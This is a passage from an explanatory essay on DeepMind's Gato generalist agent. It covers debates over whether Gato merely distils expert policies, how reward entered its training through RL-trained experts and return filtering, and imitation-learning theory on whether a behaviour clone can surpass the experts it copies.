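In another test, the full-size Gato matched the expert's success rate with the held-out shapes after 10 demonstrations and surpassed it after 100 or 1,000. The expert's score was only a baseline, because the expert, unlike Gato, had never trained on those shapes. Larger versions of Gato needed fewer demonstrations than smaller ones, although the middle-sized model got worse after fine-tuning on a single episode.

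### The distillation objection

Several machine-learning researchers saw little in these results beyond successful distillation. They argued, roughly, that a folder of all the expert policies, with a short script to open the right one for each task, would mostly play better than Gato, since the experts generally outscored it. In their view, prompting Gato amounts to choosing a file from that folder, and an engineer has to fine-tune a network for a new task in either case. A generalist is worth more than the folder only if it gains something from learning many tasks together, and the tests of transfer found little sign of that.

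The same researchers thought DeepMind had compared Gato with too weak an alternative, namely networks that had no pretraining or that had Gato's design but less data. An engineer with a new task could instead fine-tune the existing expert for the most similar task. The expert is usually smaller and takes less compute to run, and nobody has to train Gato first. However, the experts aren't always still available. The researchers also pointed out that multi-task training can range from one related task, through a group of similar tasks, to everything at once. Gato is at the far end of that range, and the robot results suggest that the best choice for a given task is somewhere in the middle.

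Oliver Sourbut made the case at greater length in *Gato's Generalisation* (2022), writing as a devil's advocate. He concluded mainly that Gato fine-tunes quickly after training on closely related tasks and slowly without it, and that training on unrelated tasks can make fine-tuning worse. He considered Gato no more general than the collection of experts it had learned from. His view slightly understates the cart-and-pole result, where training on the full dataset worked better than training on the closely related one, but it fits the other evidence well.

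Sourbut also compared Gato with DQN, the DeepMind system that first learned many Atari games from the screen by RL. DQN used a separate network for each game, with at most a little over a million weights. It had no demonstrations to copy and used about a quarter as much game experience as each of Gato's Atari experts. DQN networks for 51 games would need about 65 million weights in total, roughly a twentieth of Gato's 1.18 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because Gato's weights also had to serve 545 other control tasks, along with text and images. But divided equally among all 596 control tasks, Gato's weights come to about 2 million per task, more than DQN needed for a game. Gato could in principle have used separate weights for each task and shared nothing between them.

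He suspected that something like this had happened. Images, sensor readings and button presses arrive in recognisable patterns, so the network could identify the domain early on and handle each task with largely separate parts of itself. Reed and colleagues recorded the network's internal vectors halfway through its layers on 11 tasks and plotted the averages in two dimensions. Each task formed its own cluster, with tasks from the same domain close together. Even the held-out cart and pole task landed beside another Control Suite task. Gato therefore distinguishes between tasks, as his suspicion requires, but a network that reused the same skills everywhere would also have to do so to perform many tasks well.

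Sourbut proposed further experiments. One would train simple classifiers on each layer to find how early the network identifies its task. Another would repeat the pretraining comparison without any image data, since he expected most of the benefit of pretraining on text and images to come from learning to process images. He also asked for more held-out tasks, including some from outside the training domains, and said that any real success there would substantially change his mind. He guessed that Gato would mostly compare unfavorably with its experts on size and computation per step, and he invited evidence to the contrary.

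### The replies

Other researchers replied that putting so many unlike tasks into one network was itself an achievement. Four years earlier, DeepMind had needed PopArt, which rescales returns, to get one network to play Atari games at a fair level. For Gato, DeepMind trained an ordinary transformer on a mix of recordings without any such rescaling, and it learned the tasks together. Before Gato, it was reasonable to fear that hundreds of tasks, spanning games, robot control and conversation, would interfere so badly that the network learned none of them.

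Gato compares less well with PopArt on Atari alone. The PopArt network's median score was above 100% of the human score, so it reached human level in at least half of its 57 games, while Gato did so in 23 of 51. The PopArt network also learned by playing, without expert recordings. But it played only Atari, so it is more fairly compared with DeepMind's Atari specialist, which reached human level in 86% of its games. Copying experts made it easier to train one network on many games, partly because it avoids the problem of games having different score scales and partly because the experts had already done the hard learning, one environment at a time in most domains.

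Sceptics accepted that one network had learned all the tasks, but said they had expected it to. They argued that a hundred million weights are ample for good performance in most of Gato's domains, so different parts of a 1.2-billion-weight network could serve different domains and perform respectably in each. The disagreement is partly about what had been in doubt beforehand, which no further experiment on Gato could settle.

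The defenders' second reply was that transfer should grow with scale. A small network trained on a modest number of tasks may not learn what the tasks have in common, while a much larger one trained on far more tasks might. The critics answered that almost anything improves with scale, so the proper test is whether a broad model ever beats a narrower one trained with the same resources. Gato's experiments cannot settle this, because Reed and colleagues compared sizes only among models trained on all the data and compared datasets only at 364 million weights. Varying both together could have shown whether the benefit of unrelated data rises as the network grows. Later research outside control tasks gives the defenders some support. Researchers who trained single models on both speech and text found that the two interfered with each other in small models but began to help each other in a large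 enough one. Later robot experiments have tested the idea more directly.

A third reply is that most of Gato's tasks came from simulators and video games, which vary far less than the real world does. In Boxing, the ring and the colours are always the same, so a network can play well by reacting to particular patterns of pixels at particular places on the screen, but those reactions are useless in another game. Photographs vary in lighting, angle, background and so on, and a network that has to cope with all of this is pushed towards features that describe real objects, which are more likely to be useful elsewhere. Research on CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels, supports this account, because it found interpretable visual features only for the parts of the game that varied from level to level.

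This would explain why training on other Atari games didn't help Gato learn Boxing, while training on photographs did help it learn in DeepMind Lab, where the scenes look natural. It also fits XLand, where agents coped with new tasks from the same generator as their training tasks. If it is right, Gato transferred poorly more because of its training data than because it used one network for everything. Adding more games of the same sort would be unlikely to improve Gato, though, since the added data would have the same weakness.

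One sceptic said he would have been impressed if a person could draw an arrow on a picture to show where an object should go, and the robot then moved it there. No specialist could do this alone, because it requires an understanding of pictures that can't be learned from the robot's own data. Gato handled text, images and robot control with one set of weights, but DeepMind reported no ability that combined them in a way the experts it imitated could not already manage. Gato did follow written instructions in BabyAI, but the program it imitated there could also do this.

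## Where did reward enter Gato's training?

Reward entered Gato's training through the recordings it learned from. Most came from agents that had learned by maximising reward, and DeepMind used those agents' returns to choose which episodes Gato would copy. Gato's loss contains no reward, since it only compares the network's predictions with the recorded words and actions.

### Who made the recordings

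Reed and colleagues name a source for almost every control dataset and give its share of the training sequences. The table groups the datasets by what produced them.

| Data | What produced it | Share of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Atari (51 standard games and 28 others) | Muesli, a separate agent for each game | 19.5% |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | Muesli | 1.3% |
| DeepMind Lab | IMPALA, one agent for all tasks | 9.4% |
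| Control Suite, from sensor readings, including altered bodies | D4PG | 10.7% |
| Control Suite, from camera images | MPO | 7.1% |
| Modular RL (simulated walkers and hoppers) | D4PG | 8.2% |
| Meta-World | MPO | 9.0% |
| Procgen (16 games that generate their own levels) | R2D2 | 5.3% |
| Manipulation Playground (simulated robot arm) | an offline RL agent trained on human demonstrations | 1.7% |
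| Block stacking, simulated and real | a stacking agent transferred from simulation to the real arm | 2.7% |
| BabyAI | a scripted program | 9.1% |
| Playroom | not stated | 1.3% |
| Text, and images with text | mostly people | 14.7% |

Muesli, IMPALA, D4PG, MPO and R2D2 are all RL algorithms that improve a policy by favouring actions that lead to more reward, though they use reward in different ways. D4PG trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the return that will follow an action, and then shifts the policy towards actions with higher predicted returns. R2D2 estimates the value of every available action and mostly takes the one with the highest estimate.

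The shares in the first ten rows add up to 74.8%, so recordings of RL-trained agents made up about three-quarters of each training batch and about 88% of its control data.

Two of those ten rows are debatable. In the Manipulation Playground, people supplied the original demonstrations. An offline RL agent, trained with Critic-Regularized Regression, learned to copy the demonstrated actions, giving more weight to those that its critic rated above average. Gato then copied that agent. The stacking agent also had a more complicated history than an Atari agent, because it had to move from a simulator to a real arm. Without these two rows, the RL share is still about 70%.

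These are shares of Gato's input sequences. The loss excludes observations, so RL agents supplied less than three-quarters of the tokens Gato was trained to predict, though they supplied most of what it learned about acting.

An RL agent can supply data for tasks it never practised. The agent that generated Gato's DeepMind Lab data was trained by reinforcement on only 18 of the tasks it recorded.

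BabyAI is the clearest exception to RL in Gato's training data, because its demonstrations came from a hand-written program. This bot works out how to carry out each instruction using information about the level that an ordinary player doesn't have. Gato copied it well on almost every level, so imitation worked with an expert that had never learned from reward. However, BabyAI is a small grid world with a simple artificial language, and writing such a program for a robot that has to handle unfamiliar objects would be far harder.

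### The Playroom data

Reed and colleagues list Playroom as a single task but don't say who or what generated its recordings. The most likely source is an earlier DeepMind project, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), which describes a simulated room of the same name and a dataset of about two years of interactions between people, with video and text. In games of up to two minutes, one person, the setter, turned a prompt into an instruction, and another, the solver, tried to carry it out.

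Gato's Playroom episodes may have come from that dataset, in which case the experts were people, or from an agent trained on it. The source matters little overall, since Playroom made up only 1.3% of Gato's training sequences.

The researchers on that line of work saw human imitation as preparation for reward-based training rather than a replacement for it. In the Playhouse, a later environment with several rooms, they trained agents to imitate people so that the agents would have a "behavioural prior", a basic repertoire of sensible behaviour. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) argues that RL should be more efficient from that starting point, because people are more willing to keep interacting with an agent that already shows some competence. The project left RL for later, and DeepMind subsequently collected interactions in the Playhouse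 for that purpose, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new video game AIs learn from humans*.

### How much reinforcement came first

For each Atari game, DeepMind trained a Muesli agent for 200 million environment steps. At 60 frames a second, that is about 39 days of continuous play, even if each step lasted only one frame. The total across all 79 games is 15.8 billion steps.

Modular RL took far more. Each of its 38 bodies had its own D4PG agents. DeepMind trained them for 140 million steps and repeated the training with 30 random seeds, which are independent runs with different random starting conditions. If every run lasted the full 140 million steps, the total was

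$$38 \times 30 \times 140\ \text{million} \approx 160\ \text{billion steps}$$

A single run for each body would have needed only 5.3 billion, so nearly all of this total came from the repeats. They were probably meant to make the recordings more varied, since one good policy per body would not normally require 30 attempts. Oliver Sourbut pointed out in *Gato's Generalisation* that many of the experts each had more than 100 million steps of experience.

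Gato was trained on only a small sample of the experts' experience. Its dataset for the 51 standard Atari games contains 1.26 billion tokens. At 20 or more tokens per step, that is at most about 63 million steps, less than 1% of the 10.2 billion steps used to train those 51 experts. Gato trained on these same recordings about 40 times. Modular RL supplied about 43 billion of Gato's training tokens, counting repeats. Each step takes several tokens, so the Modular RL experts also had far more experience than Gato.

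The experts needed far more experience than Gato because they had to find out what worked. An RL agent plays badly for a long time, and most of what it tries is useless. Gato skipped that stage by training on recordings of the experts. Anyone who claims that imitation let Gato train with little computation should therefore include the computation used to train the experts, at least when somebody has to train them for the purpose. The addition is smaller when the recordings already exist or when many networks can learn from the same ones.

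One early reader concluded from Gato that anyone with specialist agents for hundreds or thousands of tasks could now merge them into one model fairly easily, by turning their data into tokens and training a transformer on them. That seems right, but most of the reinforcement happened earlier, when the specialists were trained.

### Choosing episodes by their return

DeepMind recorded most of the simulated experts while they were still learning, so the logs contained clumsy early play as well as skilled play. Reed and colleagues kept only episodes whose return was at least 80% of what they called the expert return, which they defined as

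$$G^{*}=\max_{0\le j\le N-W}\ \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=j}^{j+W-1}R_i,\qquad W=\min(1000,\;0.1N)$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes collected for the task, $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$, and $W$ is the length of a sliding window of consecutive episodes. The formula gives the highest average return in any window. This measures the best performance the agent sustained over many episodes, so a single lucky episode cannot determine the standard.

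Suppose DeepMind has 20,000 episodes of a game. A tenth of that is 2,000, so the window is capped at 1,000 episodes. If the best window averages 1,200 points, Gato trains only on episodes that scored at least 960, which is 80% of that average. The rule works as intended only when returns are positive. If the best average were −100, the threshold would be −80, which is higher than the expert's average.

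DeepMind recorded roughly 20,000 episodes per Atari game during the agents' training, or about a million for the 51 standard games. The dataset that Reed and colleagues list for those games has 63,400 episodes, about 6% of that total. The return filter probably explains much of the reduction, although they do not give a breakdown.

Gato's simulated control training was therefore filtered behaviour cloning. Filtering made a very large difference in Key-to-Door, but those recordings showed random play with very few successes. Gato's experts improved throughout their training, so unfiltered recordings would have contained plenty of competent play, and filtering probably mattered less. Reed and colleagues reported that they found filtering effective but published no comparison showing how much it helped.

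The threshold was also relative to each expert. A weak agent's episode could pass if it was close to that agent's best, so the filter did not ensure that the remaining episodes were good. This matters for DeepMind Lab, where the single expert played some tasks badly.

For block stacking, DeepMind used a simpler rule and kept only successful stacks, 387,000 of them in the simulated set. A person or program had to judge whether the red object was resting on the blue one. A model trained to imitate the successful stacks benefits from that judgement without ever receiving it as an input.

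### Prompts and robot fine-tuning

Reward also affected how Gato performed after its main training. The default prompt in the control tests was a successful demonstration. Choosing one requires a way to tell success from failure, though the choice of prompt seems to have made little difference.

The robot experiments used reward more directly. When Reed and colleagues fine-tuned Gato to stack the held-out shapes, they wanted a close comparison with earlier DeepMind work on that task. So they included failed attempts in the data as well as successful ones, and conditioned on each episode's normalised return, much as Decision Transformer does.

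This fine-tuning was therefore offline RL, or very close to it, so its results on the held-out shapes are poor examples of learning without reward. The test of stacking blue on green is a better example because a person provided the real demonstrations, although Gato had already learned from the earlier agent's stacks.

### Do the experts have to be RL agents?

Critics who saw Gato as mere distillation argued that its method required someone to train all the RL policies first, so an engineer might as well use those policies. One of Gato's defenders replied that RL policies did produce much of Gato's data, but the method doesn't require them. Behaviour cloning needs only a record of observations and actions, and the network receives no information about how the expert came to act as it did.

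The expert could be a person. To train a drone to navigate a warehouse, for example, a developer could have people fly it and train on the recordings. The expert could also be a search program that is too slow or too large to use in practice, such as one that relies on enormous tables of perfect play for chess endgames. Or it could be a hand-engineered program that works only under narrow conditions, and a network might learn to extend its behaviour to other conditions.

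Even when the expert was an RL policy, it may no longer be usable. Its owner may refuse to share it, its software may have stopped working, or somebody may have deleted it and kept the logs. Some policies also work only in simulation. An expert may learn quickly because it receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, but a real robot has only cameras, so it needs a different policy that imitates the expert from images.

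The defender's last case was a large collection of attempts by very poor or even random agents, from which an engineer keeps the few that scored well. A network trained on those few attempts may be worth using even though none of the original agents is.

These are good answers to the practical objection, since they describe many situations in which an engineer cannot simply run the expert. They are less helpful on whether reward is necessary. An RL policy that has been deleted, or that can run only in a simulator, still learned from reward. Selecting the best of many random attempts also uses reward, as Key-to-Door showed. A program computes endgame tables by working backwards from won and drawn positions, without trial and error, but the goal is still built in. People and scripted programs are the only experts on the list that need no reward signal in the machine-learning sense.

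The critic accepted that Gato had other sources of data and said he had used "RL policies" as a loose name for all of them. He argued that recordings of RL agents were responsible for the control results, which were what everyone was discussing. The shares in the table support him on Gato as DeepMind built it, but they do not count against his opponent's claim about what someone else might build with the same method.

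Demonstrations from human experts are hard to get in large quantities. Reed and colleagues acknowledged that no web-scale dataset for control existed, whereas text and images were relatively easy to collect from the internet. A web page contains the words a language model has to predict, but a video of someone cooking does not include the forces in their hands or the commands that would make a robot arm do the same. The Playroom researchers had faced a similar shortage. DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* explains that there was no ready source of behaviour to imitate, so they had to get people to produce it.

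Reed and colleagues thought the shortage might ease. They pointed to growing collections of data for offline RL, recordings of online games such as StarCraft II, and logs of human driving collected for self-driving cars. They also suggested learning from video without recorded actions, which is about as easy to find as text. Gato had not tested these proposals in 2022, though later agents have learned from people on a much larger scale.

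DeepMind also gave a reason to prefer RL agents as a source of data even if human data became plentiful. Once a simulator and a strong agent exist, the agent can produce as much high-quality data as needed, while data from the web is often poor. A person demonstrating with a 3D mouse produces one episode at a time and gets tired. RL was therefore a convenient way to produce demonstrations, and using it does not show that DeepMind considered it the only way.

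### What "without reinforcement" can mean

"Without reinforcement" accurately describes how Gato's weights were updated in its main training run. Gato did not act in any environment while it was learning, and no update depended on a reward it had earned. If an episode had passed the filter, the loss for a joystick move was the same whether the move won or lost the game.

"Without reinforcement" does not accurately describe the whole process that produced Gato. About 88% of the control sequences recorded behaviour learned through reinforcement learning (RL), the experts' returns determined which simulated episodes Gato copied, and part of the robot fine-tuning used return as an input. Reed and colleagues did not present their work as a case against RL. They thought RL could have trained the same network, either from recordings or through the network's own play.

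Gato supports the claim that supervised learning can put skills from many existing agents into one network. A stronger claim, that general agents can be built without reinforcement at any stage, would need training data from experts that had not learned from reward. Gato's best evidence for this stronger claim is the BabyAI bot, which people had to write by hand for one small world.

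## Can an imitator do better than the agents it copies?

Gato's average expert score was below 100% in all 12 simulated domains for which Reed and colleagues list one. It came closest in BabyAI, at 93.2%, and did worst on the Control Suite tasks with camera images, at 26.3%. Its average on the 51 standard Atari games was 30.9%. These gaps could reflect a general limit on imitation, or only the way DeepMind built and trained this network. If a clone can never outperform its experts, something other than imitation has to produce every improvement on them, which matters to anyone who hopes to do without reinforcement.

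### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a network learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver, who always stays near the middle of the lane. When the network makes a small mistake and drifts towards the verge, the camera shows a view that wasn't in the recordings. The network's next prediction is therefore likely to be worse, and the car drifts further, a problem known as compounding error.

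Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is complete failure. If the clone disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the expert visits, then over an episode of $T$ steps

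$$C_{\text{clone}}\le C_{\text{expert}}+T^2\epsilon$$

where $C$ is the expected total cost. With 1% error over 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as $100^2\times 0.01=100$, which means failure at every step. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the extra cost would be 1.

The square arises because there are $T$ chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil all the steps that remain. Suppose the clone has a 1% chance of a mistake at every step of a 100-step episode, and the first mistake ruins the rest. The clone then goes wrong in 63% of episodes and loses about 37 steps on average. A sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues cite gives about 29 mistakes for the same numbers. The bound overstates the damage in both cases, but the damage is still many times larger than 1% of the steps.

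Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), begins with an ordinary clone. The clone drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The developer adds these labels to the data, trains a new clone on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. After a few rounds, the data includes the view from the verge together with the right correction. The bound becomes

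$$C_{\text{clone}}\le C_{\text{expert}}+u\,T\epsilon$$

plus a constant that does not grow with $T$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in states that the clones themselves visit, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can steer back at once, $u$ is about 1, and 1% error over 100 steps adds a cost of about 1. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the corrections gain nothing. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a 3D racing game and on Super Mario Bros., and it outperformed earlier methods on both.

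DAgger needs an expert that can supply an action whenever the clone gets into a new situation. Most of DeepMind's experts were networks, so DeepMind could have queried them as often as it liked, but Gato learned only from recordings. The recordings made while an expert was still learning may have helped a little, since even a successful episode could include a mistake and a recovery.

Gato's documentation suggests that accurate prediction does not always lead to good play. Reed and colleagues chose not to report how well Gato predicted held-out recordings because they found that this did not correlate well with its returns on held-out tasks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, makes the same point about imitation in general. It advises tracing failures to gaps in the data, too little history, training choices or changed conditions, rather than to supervised learning itself.

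### When longer episodes do no harm

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that researchers had for years read too much into the quadratic bound, which they took to mean that behaviour cloning was poorly suited to long tasks. The older analysis starts from an error rate per step, whereas the newer one considers how often the clone departs from the expert at any point in an episode.

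Suppose an expert always makes the same move in the same state. Until the clone first makes a different move, it is as likely as the expert to reach any given situation, so the chance that the two disagree at some point in an episode is the same whichever of them is playing. If the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and $R$, the clone's average reward is lower than the expert's by at most $R$ times that chance. A clone that departs from the expert in 5% of episodes therefore loses at most 5% of $R$ on average, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000.

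Longer episodes could still make it harder to get the chance down to 5%. Foster and colleagues proved that they need not, provided the clone trains on the same kind of loss as Gato, known as the logarithmic loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_{\text{expert}}-J_{\text{clone}}\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is the average return, $n$ is the number of recorded episodes and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can choose from (a finite number, to keep the mathematics simple). The length of the episode does not appear. Summed over an episode, the logarithmic loss measures how probable the clone makes the expert's whole run of actions, so training controls departures over the whole episode.

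The result has several conditions:

- The network has to be able to represent the expert's policy exactly.
- It has to share its weights across time steps, as a transformer does. With separate weights for every step, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with the length of the episode.
- The total reward has to stay bounded as episodes get longer, as in a game with one point for winning. If every step can earn a point, the shortfall grows in proportion to length, which is still better than the square.
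- The expert has to be deterministic. If it acts partly at random and every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length in the worst case.

When the first two conditions hold, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on plain cloning for every set of policies. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that corrections probably help in practice, for example when the network cannot represent the expert. They also tested the prediction by cloning RL-trained experts in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game Beam Rider. As they lengthened the episodes, the clone's shortfall stayed the same in the walking task and shrank slightly in Beam Rider.

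Gato shares its weights across steps, but it probably fails the other conditions on some tasks. The BabyAI bot used information that Gato never received, so no network with Gato's inputs could copy it exactly. In the recordings, an expert that changed during training also looks like a single expert that acts partly at random. Long episodes alone can't explain Gato's low Atari average, because DeepMind's Atari specialist learned the same games by the same method and did much better.

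### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A second problem arises when the expert knows something the clone cannot see, and more data does not fix it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report co-written by Scott Reed, illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The task has two versions, one for each position of the prize, and the expert always knows which version it is.

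In the recordings, whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. A clone that doesn't know the version opens each box half the time. Suppose it opens box 1. For a model trained on the recordings, an opened box 1 implies that the prize is in box 1:

$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid\text{expert opened 1})=1,\qquad P(\text{prize in 1}\mid\text{clone opened 1})=\tfrac12$$

The second probability is correct, but the model uses the first because every action in its training data came from someone who knew where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. The model should treat its own action as an intervention, written $do(a)$, which gives no information about the hidden version of the task.

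With only one box to open, the error comes too late to affect the choice, but over a longer task it distorts later actions, as another of their examples shows. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The clone starts by giving each machine a 20% probability of being the best. If it tries machine 3 and wins nothing, correct reasoning lowers the probability that machine 3 is best to about 8%. The clone's predictions instead imply 33%, because in the recordings a play on machine 3 usually meant that machine 3 was the best. In three sample runs of 20 plays, clones of this kind settled on a wrong machine twice. In three other runs, a player that treated its past actions as interventions ended up playing mostly the best machine each time.

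Gato could make the same mistake in front of a half-open drawer if the same robot arm sometimes has to open the drawer and sometimes close it. If Gato happens to sample a push, that push enters its context and looks like the start of an expert's demonstration of closing the drawer. Prompting reduces the problem because an expert who knew the task chose the actions in the prompt, so those actions are genuine evidence of what the task is.

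Prompting only partly protects Gato from misinterpreting its own earlier actions. The default prompt fills Gato's whole context, so new observations and actions gradually push it out, except for what remains in the extra memory DeepMind added for play. A prompt from another episode cannot supply facts that change each episode, such as the BabyAI bot's private information about a level. The problem hardly arises on the real robot, where Gato reads only a single time step and so sees no earlier actions. Ortega and colleagues also expect the effect to be negligible wherever the observations make the task clear, which is true of most Atari games.

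A fuller remedy is counterfactual teaching. The clone acts, and then the expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what they would have done in its place. The loss depends on the probability the clone had given to the expert's action, but the clone's own action stays in the history. Over many episodes, the clone learns to infer the task from the results of its past actions and not from the actions themselves.

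The procedure looks much like DAgger, but it addresses a different problem, self-delusion. DAgger's advantage shrinks as the clone gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion remains however large the network or dataset is. This is consistent with the result of Foster and colleagues, which assumes that the clone could represent the expert. The clone can't do that if the expert acts on facts hidden from the clone.

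Recordings alone cannot provide counterfactual teaching in general. If the clone opens box 2 but the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording contains no continuation to learn from. Another recording that begins with box 2 may come from the other version of the task. Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings in this situation as an open problem. Reed and colleagues left counterfactual teaching with Gato for later work.

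### Asking for a better result than usual

So far, a clone could at best match its expert. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, notes that people are often puzzled about how a mimic could outperform its expert, and answers that it is not generally meant to. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the quality of the demonstrations sets a performance "ceiling" even when imitation is perfect, and proposes adding RL to get past it. But the ceiling can be high. *Physical AI* mentions tasks that clones of human demonstrators solved and the competing RL methods did not.

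An imitator can sometimes beat an expert's average by copying only the expert's better episodes. Suppose an expert averages 1,200 points, with episodes spread evenly between 600 and 1,800. Gato's rule would discard every episode below 960, and the rest would average 1,380. A clone trained on those episodes could beat the expert by 15%, but only if better decisions produced the higher scores. If luck produced them, the clone would learn the same decisions the expert makes in all its episodes and would average 1,200 again.

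Return conditioning, the method behind Decision Transformer, keeps all the episodes and asks for a high return at playing time. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what this does with unlimited data. If $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the recorded agent took action $a$ in state $s$, the new policy for a target return $g$ is

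$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

Conditioning a policy on a target return makes an action more likely if that return followed it more often than average. Suppose the recorded agent goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, and wins 10% of the episodes in which it goes left and 80% of those in which it goes right. A policy conditioned on winning goes right 47% of the time. Imitation with relabelled episodes therefore produces a large improvement, but the policy still chooses the better move slightly less than half the time.

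Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the policy's average return falls short of the target by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)T^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and $\alpha$ is the share of recorded episodes that achieved the target. The target also has to fall by the amount of each reward received. In a game without randomness the bound is zero, provided that the target occurs in the data at all.

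Even a little randomness can do a lot of harm. In one of their examples, the first action always returns slightly less than 1, say 0.9, while the second returns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Every recorded return of 1 came from the second action, so a policy given a target of 1 always chooses that action and averages 0.1. A target of 0.9 solves this case, but in another of their examples no target works. Ortega and colleagues had identified a related problem. Choosing a target return is an action, but a model that conditions on it may treat it as evidence about hidden facts.

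Rare successes are a problem even when the environment isn't random. Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point wandering on a plane, with +1 for each moment in a goal area and −1 for each moment in a ring around it. Random walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so very few episodes had a positive total, and the return-conditioned networks never learned to earn one. Return conditioning also cannot, in general, stitch together parts of different episodes, even with unlimited data, whereas conventional offline RL can. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) continues research on the method.

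Cloning the top share of episodes has much the same guarantees and limits, and Gato's 80% filter is a similar method. DeepMind's Atari specialist fits this account, because it fell below human level only in the seven games where its experts also did. This is a rough test because it compares the specialist with people, not with its experts. In any of the seven games, the specialist could have beaten its expert and still scored below the human average.

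Robot stacking is the one case in which Gato clearly outscored what Reed and colleagues call the expert. That expert had not trained on the test shapes, which gave Gato an advantage unrelated to surpassing a demonstrator. The demonstrations used for fine-tuning seem to have come from the same agent, or one very like it, so Gato may also have surpassed its demonstrator. But DeepMind had conditioned this version on return, so if Gato did surpass its demonstrator, it did so with a reward label on every episode.

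### Outvoting the experts

An imitator can outperform the agents it copies without reward labels by learning from many imperfect experts. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million weights to predict the next character in records of online chess games. They started with about a billion games and kept only those between players below a chosen rating. The models received the moves and result of each game but not the players' ratings. Two models, one trained on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players rated up to 1300, both reached a rating of about 1500.

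They did this only when Zhang and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable move. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move about as often as it appears in the training data for similar positions, so its expected reward is an average over the experts and cannot exceed that of the best one. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. In the slot-machine example, the expert played the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A clone that knew which version of the game it faced would also play the best machine 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, but nearly always at a temperature close to zero.

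The vote helps only if the experts' mistakes differ. Weak chess players blunder at different moments, so the majority often finds a good move where a single player might not. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. Voting would keep a mistake that most players share and discard a good move that almost nobody plays. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in its data.

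They also proved that a vote can combine experts who each play well in different situations and at random elsewhere. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this work and describes skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization as three ways a model can exceed its sources. In its experiments, simulated experts with different knowledge generated the training data, and several kinds of diversity in that data helped models exceed those experts.

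Gato had little opportunity to benefit from averaging across experts. For most of its Atari games, the data came from a single expert at different stages of training. Reed and colleagues write that Gato samples its actions but don't give the temperature. If it was 1, then according to the averaging argument Gato could not do better than the best expert.

The simulated walkers and hoppers came closest to giving Gato many experts to copy, with 30 separately trained runs for each body. Gato averaged only 62.9% of the expert score there. That is weak evidence against voting, because separately trained walkers may have different gaits, and combining the most popular position for each joint might not produce a working walk. The theory also doesn't fit these tasks neatly, since it assumes that all the experts face the same situations. Running the finished Gato again at several temperatures would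 have tested whether voting could help, without any new training.

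## Why was Gato taken as a sign that pretraining alone would produce agents?

Most of the people who got excited about Gato in May 2022 were impressed that a network trained much like a language model could act at all, and in so many settings. They were not asking whether it could beat the experts it imitated. According to O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, Gato set off a debate about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI about as capable and adaptable as a person, was now just a matter of scale.

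### The argument

Hardly anyone wrote the argument out in full, but most versions of it run like this:

1. A network trained only to predict will act once a program connects its predictions to a set of controls.
2. Gato did so on hundreds of unlike tasks with one set of weights.
3. Larger versions of Gato did better than smaller ones.
4. A much larger predictor, trained on more varied recordings, would therefore be a general agent.

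It is almost obvious that a model that predicts actions can also be used to act. The number of tasks Gato learned was more surprising, because earlier attempts to train one network on many games had run into trouble.

The main reason was that Gato was expected to improve with size. When one reader objected that Gato was generally no better than specialised agents, another answered that the same had been true of GPT-3's predecessors. Without further training, GPT-1 was the best system at almost nothing, and GPT-2 often did worse than specialised methods too. On this view, a small early model should be judged by whether it improves with scale and whether its faults are easy to fix. Gato's faults looked easy to fix. DeepMind had kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time, and its context window was short. By one estimate, training Gato cost about $50,000 in rented computing,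 compared with more than $11 million for PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time.

Readers asked each other what a Gato 10, 100 or 1,000 times larger could do if its data grew by the same factor. The cost of training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so the largest of these would cost about a million times as much as Gato:

$$\$50{,}000\times 1{,}000\times 1{,}000=\$50\ \text{billion}$$

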